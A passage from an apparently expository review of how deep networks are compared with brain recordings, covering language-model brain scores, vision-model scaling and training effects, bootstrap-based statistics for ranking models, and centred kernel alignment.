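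Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because brain scores for a long audiobook are low, which leaves little room for differences between models to show. This is possible, but Pasquiou and colleagues did find clear differences between architectures and between trained and untrained networks on the same recordings. The range of training may be a better explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a strong correlation between word prediction and brain score up to about 2 billion tokens, and a much weaker one afterwards. Early in training nearly everything improves together, so nearly any two measures will correlate. Once the brain score has levelled off, it has little variation left for perplexity to explain.

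The models that Gao and colleagues tested show more clearly that word prediction and brain score can vary independently. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* gives each model's average prediction loss on the articles, which is the logarithm of perplexity up to a constant factor. The loss was almost the same for LLaMA-7B (4.876) and LLaMA-13B (4.873), although the larger model predicted brain activity better. The loss for Alpaca-7B was 5.378, so tuning made word prediction clearly worse, but the brain score didn't change.

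Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, question whether the success of word-predicting networks at predicting brain activity shows that the brain also learns by prediction. They suggest that predicting words is one of several ways a network can discover features of language, such as parts of speech and topics, that are useful for many purposes. Brain activity reflects many of these features, so a network that has them will predict it well even if the brain doesn't learn by prediction.

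To test this, they took 97 sets of features from word embeddings, language models, translation models and networks trained to label words. They fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. They also measured how well each set predicted the next word and how well it could reconstruct the other 96 sets, which they call its generality. For this they compressed each set to 20 dimensions so that large sets would have no advantage.

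Brain scores correlated at 0.85 with next-word prediction and at 0.86 with generality, so the data favour neither explanation. Antonello and Huth then took one translation network out of the collection and measured how well each set of features could reconstruct its activations. This measure correlated with brain scores at 0.78. The reasoning of the 2021 study would therefore imply that the brain's goal in listening to English is to translate it into German, even though none of the five listeners spoke German fluently.

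The 97 sets are also a mixed collection, and many are different layers of the same network. They come from only 14 sources, so the correlations are less precise than they would be with 97 independent points. This imprecision doesn't weaken the argument that several correlations of about the same size cannot identify a cause.

Antonello and Huth's other test compares layers within one network, so the architecture and training text are the same for every layer. The 12th and last layer of GPT-2 Small predicts the next word best. If the brain represents such predictions, this layer should explain variance in brain responses that earlier layers don't. The ninth layer had the highest brain score, and adding the 12th to it explained no additional variance anywhere in the cortex. The middle layers were also the most general.

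Defenders of the prediction theory can reply that the brain may predict ideas instead of particular words, or that it learned its features through prediction but does not represent predictions from moment to moment. Antonello and Huth accept that both are possible, and say that their results are not evidence against prediction in the brain. They object that defenders then need to say what recordings would count against the theory. fMRI may also be too slow to show predictions that last a fraction of a second.

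A stronger experiment would train one architecture on one text with several different tasks. The closest so far is Pasquiou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and BERT, in which BERT, which fills in missing words, scored higher than GPT-2, which predicts the next word. But BERT also receives the words that follow, so a fair comparison would have to give both networks the same context.

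## What still separates vision models once their training is matched?

Vision researchers can match their networks' training more closely than most language researchers can. Many public image networks learned the same task from the same photographs, and a university laboratory can train hundreds of small ones from scratch. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) started with nine public networks, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters.

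### What training adds and what fitting adds

Storrs and colleagues used RSA to compare the networks with fMRI recordings of IT cortex in 24 people who looked at 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Without fitting, RSA can give a low score to a network that has the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, if two networks both detect edges at every angle but one has most of its units devoted to vertical edges, they will differ in which images they represent as similar.

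To correct for this, Storrs and colleagues took the first 100 principal components of each layer and computed a dissimilarity matrix from each one. They fitted non-negative weights to these matrices so that the weighted sum matched the brain's matrix as closely as possible. They combined the layers in the same way, then tested the result on images and people they had not used for fitting. They also tested an untrained version of each network, with random weights that had the same mean and spread in each layer as the trained network's.

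The average shares of explainable variance were:

| | Features as they are | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

(Both columns include weights for whole layers. The paper gives the score for trained networks without reweighting as 0.19 in one place and 0.21 in another.)

Training adds 0.07 without reweighting and 0.27 with it. A network with both reaches 0.48, whereas it would reach only 0.28 if their effects added up. Storrs and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training gives networks features that are important in IT, but not in the proportions found there. This is plausible because none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is "person" or "face".

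Reweighting also brought the networks' scores closer together. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the noise ceiling varied when the researchers resampled the people and images, and afterwards none did. MobileNet had the lowest score of all when untrained and not reweighted, and the highest when trained and reweighted. The results for V1 were similar, with 10 differing pairs before reweighting and none after.

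The most likely explanation is that training on the same photographs gave all nine networks much the same features in different proportions, and that reweighting removed those differences. All nine also share a general architecture, in which each layer applies local filters to the previous layer's output.

But the experiment could only detect fairly large differences. Three of the nine networks were statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the noise ceiling, even though the average network explained only about half of the explainable variance. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy predicted the brain scores, but with nine networks a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. Storrs and colleagues also had only one trained copy of each architecture, so they could not tell whether differences in scores came from the architecture or from the random starting weights.

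### From public networks to purpose-built ones

Studies of larger collections of public networks found similar results. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, compared 72 networks on fMRI recordings from 16 visual regions. Even stark differences in architecture, such as having no convolution, had very little effect on the scores. The training task had clearer effects. In 2024 Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks on the Natural Scenes Dataset, using controlled subsets to isolate the effects of architecture, learning objective and training images. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

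Comparisons of public networks depend on what other people have trained. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks of their own. They used several families of architecture and also made 33 variants of ResNet-18 that differed only in width or depth. The training images came from ImageNet or from EcoSet, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They trained some networks on the whole dataset and others on 1 to 300 images per category.

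They scored the networks on recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system: V1, V2, V4 and IT. They chose each network's layers using the same recordings they scored it on, which can inflate scores. However, they got almost exactly the same results on private recordings they hadn't used to choose layers.

### The curve that describes the plateau

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the scores with a curve, which Gokce and colleagues later used for eight brain datasets:

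$$S = E - A\left(X + 10^{\lambda}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

$S$ is the brain score, and $X$ is the amount of one resource used in training: the number of images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. As in the curve for the number of fitting images, $E$ is the plateau, and $A$ and $\alpha$ describe the gap below it. The new term, $10^{\lambda}$, keeps the curve nearly flat until $X$ is large enough to matter. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the ridge penalty.)

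For example, suppose $E = 0.50$, $A = 1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 3$, and $X$ is the number of training images:

| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.254 |
| 1,000 | 0.281 |
| 10,000 | 0.345 |
| 100,000 | 0.400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.437 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.460 |

The first 100 images barely raise the score, because 100 is small compared with $10^3$. The score rises fastest between 1,000 and 100,000 images, and each tenfold increase after that adds less than the one before. Gokce and Schrimpf introduced the extra term for vision transformers and ConvNeXts, because the scores of these models barely rose until the models had a fair amount of data. They leave the term out where a curve fits better without it.

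For brain scores averaged over the four areas, the fitted curve was

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}$$

where $\tilde C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. Each tenfold increase closes about 31% of the remaining gap to 0.48. The curve gives 0.39 at $10^{18}$ operations, 0.42 at $10^{19}$ and 0.44 at $10^{20}$.

Gokce and Schrimpf also measured how well the networks reproduced the pattern of errors that primates make when recognising objects. That score kept improving with scale. Its fitted curve approaches 1, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations if the curve held that far, which nobody can check.

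The scores are normalised, so a plateau of 0.48 leaves much of the reproducible brain activity unexplained. But the networks are not the only limit on the score. The V1 and V2 recordings covered only 315 images, of which 90% were available to fit the mapping. More fitting images raise brain scores, so longer recordings would probably have raised the plateau.

The 2026 study gives better evidence that scores level off. It mostly reused the networks from 2025, so it tests whether the finding holds across brain datasets more than across networks. Scores flattened on all eight datasets, from macaque electrode recordings to human EEG, and with other measures of similarity as well as the linear mapping. Public networks that Gokce and colleagues had not used to fit the curves also followed them, including some much larger networks with different learning objectives.

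### More images or a larger network?

Training on more images raised scores more than enlarging the network did. When Gokce and Schrimpf increased only the number of parameters, the fitted plateau was 0.44. When they increased the number of images, it was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. They also fitted both factors together:

$$1 - S = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images processed in training, and $E$ is now the part of the shortfall that increasing $N$ or $D$ cannot remove. According to this fit, $D$ should grow in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.7, and $N$ in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.3. With ten times the budget, a laboratory should therefore use about five times as many images and a network twice as large.

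This advice depends on how the networks were trained. Most went through their images 100 times, so a network with ten times as many images also received ten times as many weight updates. Part of the benefit of more data may therefore come from longer training. Larger networks also needed more images to reach the same score, and no network in the main suite had more than about 1.5 million. A large network could have scored poorly because it had too few images.

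Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, compared sizes with far more data. They worked with DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from photographs without labels. They trained four sizes on the same 1.7 billion images and predicted fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset:

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
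|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

(These are raw correlations averaged over many voxels, including ones far outside the visual areas, so they are much lower than the normalised scores above.)

A network about 50 times as large gains 0.011, and each step up in size adds less than the last. A shortage of images probably doesn't explain these small gains. Some of the improvement may come from width, since the larger versions have more features per layer. Size helped mostly in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, rather than in V1 and V2.

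Raugel and colleagues say that the largest models score highest, but it is unclear whether this holds for the fifth and largest version, which has 7 billion parameters. In a separate analysis, they report an average correlation of 0.09 for it, lower than even the small version's. The two analyses may have averaged over different voxels, in which case the numbers are not comparable.

The 7-billion version's average correlation was 0.03 before a very long training run and reached half of its final value after about 2% of the run, or roughly 800 million images. Early visual areas reached half of their final scores first and prefrontal areas last. Across 15 regions, the time taken to reach half of the final score correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Ranking models only on early visual cortex could therefore make further training look pointless while predictions of higher areas are still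 improving.

### Why early gaps between architectures close

ResNets and EfficientNets predicted the macaque recordings fairly well even with random weights. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more images before their scores rose. With enough training, all four families approached similar scores.

Gokce and Schrimpf attribute the gap to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a design before training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it treats nearby pixels as related from the start. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn from examples how to combine them. Once the transformer has seen enough examples, the convolutional network's built-in assumption gives it less of an advantage.

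Convolution alone can't account for the early lead, because ConvNeXts are also convolutional and started low. Smaller design choices matter too. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) found that changing how an untrained network rescaled its activations changed its match with early visual cortex. Training also varied within the 2025 suite, because Gokce and Schrimpf used the original developers' settings for vision transformers and ConvNeXts and a common recipe for the rest. These differences can't affect scores before training, but they may have changed how quickly each family caught up.

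The learning objective also affects how quickly a model's score improves during training. A small vision transformer needed many more training steps to reach a given score when it learned from labels than when it learned without them, while ResNet-50 improved at about the same rate either way. If training stopped early, the size of the difference between the two architectures would therefore depend on the objective.

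Architecture mattered again when Gokce and colleagues continued training the networks on brain recordings. The small vision transformer, ViT-S, improved on nearly every dataset, while ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S gained little and sometimes got worse. The gains were modest, at most about 0.01 to 0.02 on a dataset, but they usually carried over to recordings made with other instruments. Networks that score similarly after ordinary training can therefore differ in how much they learn from brain data. The gains also show that the same transformer design can exceed the plateau with a different training signal.

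### How much do the training images matter?

Konkle and Alvarez changed the training photographs while keeping the architecture and learning method fixed. Their network was a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network with eight layers. It learned without labels, using instance-prototype contrastive learning. This method makes five altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It then trains the network to give these copies activations that are similar to each other and different from those of other recent photographs.

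They trained one such network on ImageNet as a baseline. They trained the others on a different set of object photographs, on scenes, on faces, or on a smaller or larger mixture of all three. They tested the networks on two fMRI datasets, one with eight items at five orientations each and one with 72 everyday objects. They fitted a mapping for each voxel, used it to predict responses to new images, and compared the dissimilarity matrices of the predicted responses with the brain's.

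The choice of training photographs made little difference overall, changing the correlation from the baseline by less than 0.044 on average. The clear exception was the network trained only on faces, which did much worse in the higher visual areas on the rotated items, and the largest drop in the comparison was 0.202. But this network still matched the baseline in the most advanced area on the everyday objects.

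This is consistent with the 224-network study's finding that training images mattered most, because the largest of several effects can still be small. Its size also depends on which image collections the researchers compare. Networks learn similar things from two broad collections of photographs but miss a lot when trained on a very narrow one. Gokce and Schrimpf saw the same pattern in their suite, where networks trained on a large version of ImageNet fell on the curve predicted from the smaller version, and networks trained only on scenes fell below it. Training on handwritten digits barely raised the score.

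Raugel and colleagues tested a more extreme contrast in training images within the DINOv3 family. They trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter version for the same number of steps on 10 million images each. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three predicted brain activity better after training than before, but the copy trained on ordinary photographs scored best in most regions, including V1.

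The direction of this result is believable, but the reported p-value, below 0.001, is hard to interpret. The paper describes a Wilcoxon test across subjects, and with eight people that test cannot give a p-value below about 0.004. The calculation must have counted something other than people, such as training checkpoints. The comparison also used only one trained network for each kind of image.

More training images do not always make a model better at predicting brain data. Ren and Bashivan compared versions of ResNet50 and ResNeXt trained on ImageNet, on scenes, on 400 million captioned images from the internet and on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The ImageNet versions predicted macaque V4 best, on both natural and synthetic test images. ImageNet has only about a million photographs, so quantity cannot explain its lead. The content of the photographs may not fully explain it either, because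 a network trained on captions also learns a different task from one trained on categories.

Even image size can matter. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) trained the network VGG16 on ImageNet at two resolutions and used it to predict recordings from mouse visual cortex. The noise-corrected score was 0.260 with images 224 pixels wide and 0.332 with images 64 pixels wide. Mice have blurry vision, so the smaller images are closer to what a mouse sees. The architecture, images and labels were otherwise the same, yet the gap of 0.072 is larger than most of the gaps between architectures in that study.

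### Labels, alterations and the learning objective

Konkle and Alvarez also trained networks with category labels, using the same architecture and photographs as for their unlabelled method. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the networks trained without labels predicted the brain data as well as or better than those trained with them. In the other four, the advantage of the labelled networks did not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Yet the networks trained without labels were much worse at separating ImageNet's categories, with 37% accuracy compared with 59% for the labelled networks.

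Nayebi and colleagues found a clear difference between the two kinds of learning in mice. Their recordings covered six visual areas and 118 photographs of natural scenes, each shown 50 times. Their unlabelled objective, instance recognition, also trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. Some of the noise-corrected scores were:

| Architecture | Trained with labels | Instance recognition |
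|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.373 | 0.413 |
| VGG16 | 0.332 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.358 | 0.390 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.377 | 0.391 |
| MouseNet | 0.311 | 0.360 |

(All of these networks used ImageNet photographs 64 pixels wide. MouseNet's design follows the known wiring of the mouse brain.)

All 12 architectures tested with both objectives scored higher with instance recognition, by between 0.010 and 0.049. But instance recognition also needs altered copies of each photograph, with random crops, flips and colour changes, so the network sees more varied images than it normally would with labels. That variety alone could have raised the scores.

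Nayebi and colleagues trained AlexNet with labels on images altered in the same ways, and its brain score did not improve. The alterations alone are not enough, so the higher score probably comes from the objective or from its combination with the alterations.

Architecture also mattered in these recordings. When the 12 architectures were trained for instance recognition on the same photographs, their scores still ranged from 0.360 to 0.413. AlexNet, one of the shallower designs, scored highest, and MouseNet scored lowest despite its biological wiring. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that mouse vision is a shallow, general-purpose system, unlike the deeper primate system, which depends more on recognising objects. Earlier work on macaques had found that models trained on the two kinds of objective predicted neurons about equally well, so a ranking of objectives from one species may not hold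 in another.

### Has the difference gone, or can the measure not see it?

The convergence may mean that architecture matters little once a network has learned enough from natural photographs. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide direct evidence for this. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (directions along which a network's activations vary) in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Many dimensions were specific to one network, but a core set appeared in nearly all of them, and these matched human fMRI data best. Reducing each network to its ten or so most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

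The same result could also mean that the networks still differ but the measure does not detect the differences. If about ten shared dimensions produce nearly the whole score, two networks could differ in hundreds of others and still score about the same. Those other dimensions might be irrelevant to the brain, but they might also matter for images that the experiment did not include, or produce activity too weak for fMRI to detect.

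*Representation Biases* (2026) describes how a comparison could make two networks look alike when they differ. Networks tend to represent some features much more strongly than others, for instance because those features are simpler or more common in the training data, even when the weaker features also matter. If the strongest features dominate the comparison, it could miss differences in the weaker ones.

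Fitting can also hide differences. This may have happened in Storrs and colleagues' study, where eight pairs differed before fitting but not after. Konkle and Alvarez found another case when they repeated their analysis with ordinary RSA, which involves no fitting. Most of their conclusions held, but on the rotated items, networks trained with labels matched the most advanced visual area better than those trained without, a difference that had not appeared in the fitted comparison.

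The same kinds of linear mapping do, however, reveal large gaps between architectures early in training, between photographs and handwritten digits, and between learning objectives in mice. Any remaining differences among well-trained networks must be smaller than these or involve features that the usual photographs barely test.

Some evidence suggests that the photographs are part of the problem. Ren and Bashivan's 38 networks were further apart on synthetic images than on natural ones. Those networks differed in both training and architecture, so the experiment does not show which of these differences the natural images had hidden. Researchers could test this better by taking networks with matched training and equal scores, finding images for which their mappings predict different brain responses, and recording the responses to those images. If they could find no such images, the first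 reading would be much more convincing.

Even if the networks have converged with one another, they still do not match the brain. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI. The best networks fully captured how lower visual areas represent real-world objects, but none fully captured higher areas, or artificial objects at any level. The shortfall was similar whatever the architecture or training. Konkle and Alvarez's networks likewise explained only about 30% of the explainable variance in the most advanced area for everyday objects, whether they were trained with or without labels. More accurate networks did no better, nor did one trained on video from cameras worn by babies. Konkle and Alvarez suspect that all these networks rely too much on texture and miss an object's overall shape.

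## When is one model's lead over another real?

Networks with matched training often score nearly the same, so many rankings depend on tiny gaps. A lead is real if it would probably persist in a repeat of the experiment with new subjects, stimuli and measurement noise. If the claim is about an architecture rather than one set of trained weights, the repeat must also include retraining the network from different random starting weights.

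### Error bars for a difference

A researcher comparing two models needs the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty of either score. Both models predict the same recordings, so a drowsy subject or an unusually easy set of images tends to move both scores together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_A-S_B) = \mathrm{Var}(S_A)+\mathrm{Var}(S_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_A,S_B)$$

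Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the brain scores of models A and B, and the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, measures how much their errors rise and fall together. Suppose each score has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 0.02, and the errors correlate at 0.95. The standard error of the difference is then only 0.006. A lead of 0.02 is about three times that standard error, even though the error bars of the two scores overlap.

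The opposite mistake is to treat every voxel as a separate piece of evidence. If there are $m$ voxels, the standard error of the average lead is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error in one voxel's difference between the models and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voxels. With 10,000 voxels and $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard error would be 0.001 if the voxels were independent. With a correlation of just 0.05, it is 0.022. The 10,000 voxels then provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and recording more of them would hardly help.

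Correlations between voxels are hard to avoid. Neighbouring voxels share blood vessels and scanner noise, a person's alertness affects all of their voxels, and every voxel in the study responds to the same test images.

Pairs that share an image or a person are not independent, so counting each pair as a separate sample can make an average look more precise than it is. In RSA, 100 images make 4,950 pairs, but each image belongs to 99 of them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 pairs of people drawn from only 10 people, so it divided by 10 instead of 50 when estimating how precise the average was.

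### Which repeat of the experiment?

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for comparing models with RSA in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. They first ask what the conclusion should apply to. Researchers who study finger movements can record all five fingers, so they don't need to generalise to other fingers. Vision researchers usually want a conclusion about images in general, so they have to treat both their images and their subjects as random samples.

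Many researchers instead calculate each model's score for each subject and run a t-test on the differences. This test accounts for variation between subjects but not between stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on smaller random samples, which often favoured one model by chance. Adding subjects made the estimate of this chance advantage more precise, so tests that did not account for variation between stimuli produced more false positives. With 40 subjects, the false positive rate was 60% instead of the intended 5%.

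Electrode studies commonly use two monkeys, which is too few to support a conclusion about monkeys in general. If two models were equally good, the same model would score higher on both animals half the time by chance. With eight people, the same model would score higher on all eight less than 1% of the time.

Resampling one dataset can't show whether a lead holds on a very different dataset. Gokce and colleagues compared a few extra models across their eight datasets. A ResNet-152 they trained to resist misleading changes to images did best on the electrode and EEG recordings, but Qwen3-VL-2B, a model of images and text, did best on fMRI and MEG.

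### Resampling subjects and stimuli together

The procedure uses the bootstrap, which imitates repeats of an experiment by drawing from the data with replacement. If an experiment had 20 subjects and 100 images, the researcher draws 20 subjects and 100 images at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the difference between the models for each of thousands of such draws. The variance of these differences estimates how much the difference would vary between experiments. When an image appears more than once in a draw, the researcher leaves out its dissimilarity to itself, because every model correctly predicts that this is zero.

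Drawing both subjects and images counts the measurement noise too often. The true variance of the difference has three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{cond}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The first part comes from the choice of subjects and the second from the choice of stimuli, which the paper calls conditions. The third comes from measurement noise and from subjects reacting differently to particular stimuli. Resampling only the subjects gives $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, because subjects differ partly through noise. Resampling only the stimuli likewise gives $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{cond}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{cond}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Resampling both includes the noise once through the subjects, once through the stimuli and once through their combination:

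$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{cond}}+3\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

Schütt and colleagues therefore run all three bootstraps and combine them so that the extra noise cancels:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}} = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{cond}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the three parts are 1, 2 and 3, in units of 0.0001. The true variance is 6. The bootstraps give 4 for subjects, 5 for stimuli and 12 for both, and the corrected value is $2(4+5)-12 = 6$. The standard error is then 0.024 instead of 0.035. With 20 subjects, a lead has to be about 2.1 standard errors to be significant, so a lead of 0.06 passes with the correction and fails without it. (The full formula also adjusts for small numbers of subjects and stimuli.)

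Storrs and colleagues used the uncorrected version in their study of nine ImageNet networks. That version makes a test too cautious, which may be one reason they found so few differences.

The researcher next divides the difference by its standard error and runs a t-test. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ at the 5% level by chance. The researcher therefore corrects for the number of comparisons, and uses the same kind of test to compare each model with the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

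Testing a model's RSA score against zero is much less informative than testing it against another model's score. Very similar images produce similar activity in almost any visual system, so even a poor model usually has a positive RSA score.

When a model has weights to fit, each bootstrap draw also needs cross-validation, with separate subjects and stimuli for fitting and testing. Different random divisions of the data give different scores, so the procedure uses two divisions per draw and subtracts the variance that random division adds.

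Schütt and colleagues tested the method by simulating fMRI data from one layer of AlexNet and trying to identify that layer. The estimated uncertainty was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, and a wrong layer scored significantly better than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. This error rate would be higher for models that are more alike than these layers.

A comparison can be biased even when its error bars are accurate. A voxel averages over many neurons. In another set of simulations, analyses that ignored this averaging systematically picked the wrong layer, and more data would only have made that mistake look more certain.

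### What carries over to encoding models

Encoding models have the same problem, because the extra noise appears in any experiment where subjects and stimuli jointly determine the result. But an encoding model's score also depends on the data used to fit its mapping. Researchers usually fit the mapping once and estimate uncertainty from the test data alone, so their error bars leave out how much the scores would change with different training images.

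To include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training images, a researcher has to resample those images and refit every mapping, perhaps thousands of times for each network. The researcher has to split the images into training and test sets before resampling, or copies of one image could end up in both. When the stimuli are stories, it makes sense to resample whole stories or long passages, because neighbouring moments are not independent.

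An option that takes less computation is to fit every mapping on a separate set of data and then resample only the test subjects and stimuli. This only shows that A beats B when both use these fitting data, and the order of two networks can change with the amount of fitting data.

### Networks from the same family

Regressions of brain score on model size or training data have a similar problem, because networks, like voxels, are not independent. Gokce and colleagues list 620 training runs in their main collection. After merging runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), 335 configurations remain. They use 60 architecture variants from six families, and 217 of the runs, more than a third, are ResNets. If something unrelated to size gives ResNets high scores, it affects all 217 runs, and a regression that treats them as independent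 will give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

The collection still provides good evidence about how more training affects models within each family, because the researchers deliberately varied the amount of training. It provides much less evidence about architectures outside the six families. Even the 12 public models they used as an outside check are all ConvNeXts or vision transformers, which are two of those six.

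Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, found that language models with better benchmark results matched fMRI recordings better (r = 0.89 across 36 models, p < $10^{-12}$). But several of the models come from the same families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and some are fine-tuned versions of others, so they are not independent. If the 36 models provided only as much evidence as six independent ones, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.02. The relationship may well be real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the published p-value suggests.

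A better analysis would give each family its own baseline and test whether larger members score higher than smaller ones. To generalise to new families, a researcher can resample whole families instead of single models. With six families, the resulting interval will be rough because so few families provide little evidence.

### Two training runs of one network

Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different networks. This variation matters for the claim that one architecture is better than another, but not for a choice between two downloadable networks, whose weights are fixed.

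Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the recordings add a standard error of 0.003 to the difference between two architectures. With one trained copy of each, the total standard error is $\sqrt{0.003^2+2\times0.005^2} = 0.0077$. A lead of 0.009, the gap between first and seventh place on the original Brain-Score leaderboard, would be well within the range of chance. Averaging five copies of each architecture lowers the standard error to 0.0044, which makes the same lead about two standard errors.

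Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, go further and include the training run in the noise ceiling. Their *integrated reliability* has the same form as the earlier joint ceiling for models and human ratings:

$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between matching dimensions of two training runs and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the brain recordings.

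Suppose two runs correlate at 0.5, so half of the variance in each is shared and the rest is specific to that run. If only the shared half is related to brain responses, no run can correlate with noise-free brain responses above $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. With a brain reliability of 0.714, as in the earlier example with ten showings, the limit falls to 0.60. A raw score of 0.55 is then 92% of this joint limit, but only 65% of the ceiling computed from the brain data alone.

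The joint limit applies to a training recipe, not to every network it produces. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so the features peculiar to one run are not measurement noise, and some could match the brain by chance. Dividing by the joint limit would also be a poor way to rank architectures, because if two had equal raw scores, the one whose runs agree less would get the higher normalised score.

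The limit is more useful for diagnosis. If a score is close to it, inconsistent training may be holding the model back. If the score is far below it, the model and the brain really differ. Chen and Bonner compared ResNets trained from different seeds with fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The similarity between networks and brains fell rapidly beyond the strongest principal components, even though many weaker ones were still reliable in both, so unreliable training can't explain the whole gap. A simulation reproduced this pattern. Their conference abstract *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* (2024) describes a broader ceiling that covers trials, subjects and training runs together.

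### Centred kernel alignment

A lead can survive new subjects, new stimuli and new training runs but disappear when the researcher changes the similarity measure. Besides linear prediction and RSA, a common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It builds a table $K$ from the network's activations, after subtracting each feature's average over the stimuli. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the sum over features of the activation for stimulus $i$ times the activation for stimulus $j$, so it is large when the two stimuli have strong, similar effects. A table $L$ does the same for the brain, and

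$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is close to what RSA does with dissimilarities. Alex Williams explains in *Mind over metrics* (The Transmitter) that the two are formally equivalent when RSA also subtracts averages.

The basic formula overstates similarity when datasets are small. In both tables, every stimulus resembles itself much more than it resembles the others, and this alone makes the tables look alike. For random noise with 100 images, 1,000 voxels and 10,000 network features, the formula gives about 0.95. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates the problem on fMRI and MEG recordings. The debiased version, which Gokce and colleagues use, leaves out each stimulus's similarity to itself and averages about zero for random data.

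### Why the measures give different orders

Written in terms of principal components, the numerator of CKA is

$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij} = \sum_a\sum_b \lambda_a\,\mu_b\,c_{ab}^2$$

up to a constant factor. $\lambda_a$ is the variance of the network's activations along component $a$, $\mu_b$ is the variance of the brain's responses along component $b$, and $c_{ab}$ is the correlation between the two components across stimuli. Strong components therefore dominate the score. A linear mapping can instead give a weak component a large weight, so a feature can predict a voxel well even if it varies very little in the network.

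For example, suppose eight of ten voxels respond to whether an object is alive and the other two respond to its size, all equally strongly and without noise. The two properties are uncorrelated across the images. Model A has a feature for each property, but its size feature has ten times the variance of its feature for being alive. Model B has only the feature for being alive.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
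|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction, average correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CKA | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.70 | 0.89 |

(Procrustes similarity rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. It adds up the overlaps between components, where CKA adds up their squares, so strong components dominate it less. Linear prediction here has almost no ridge penalty.)

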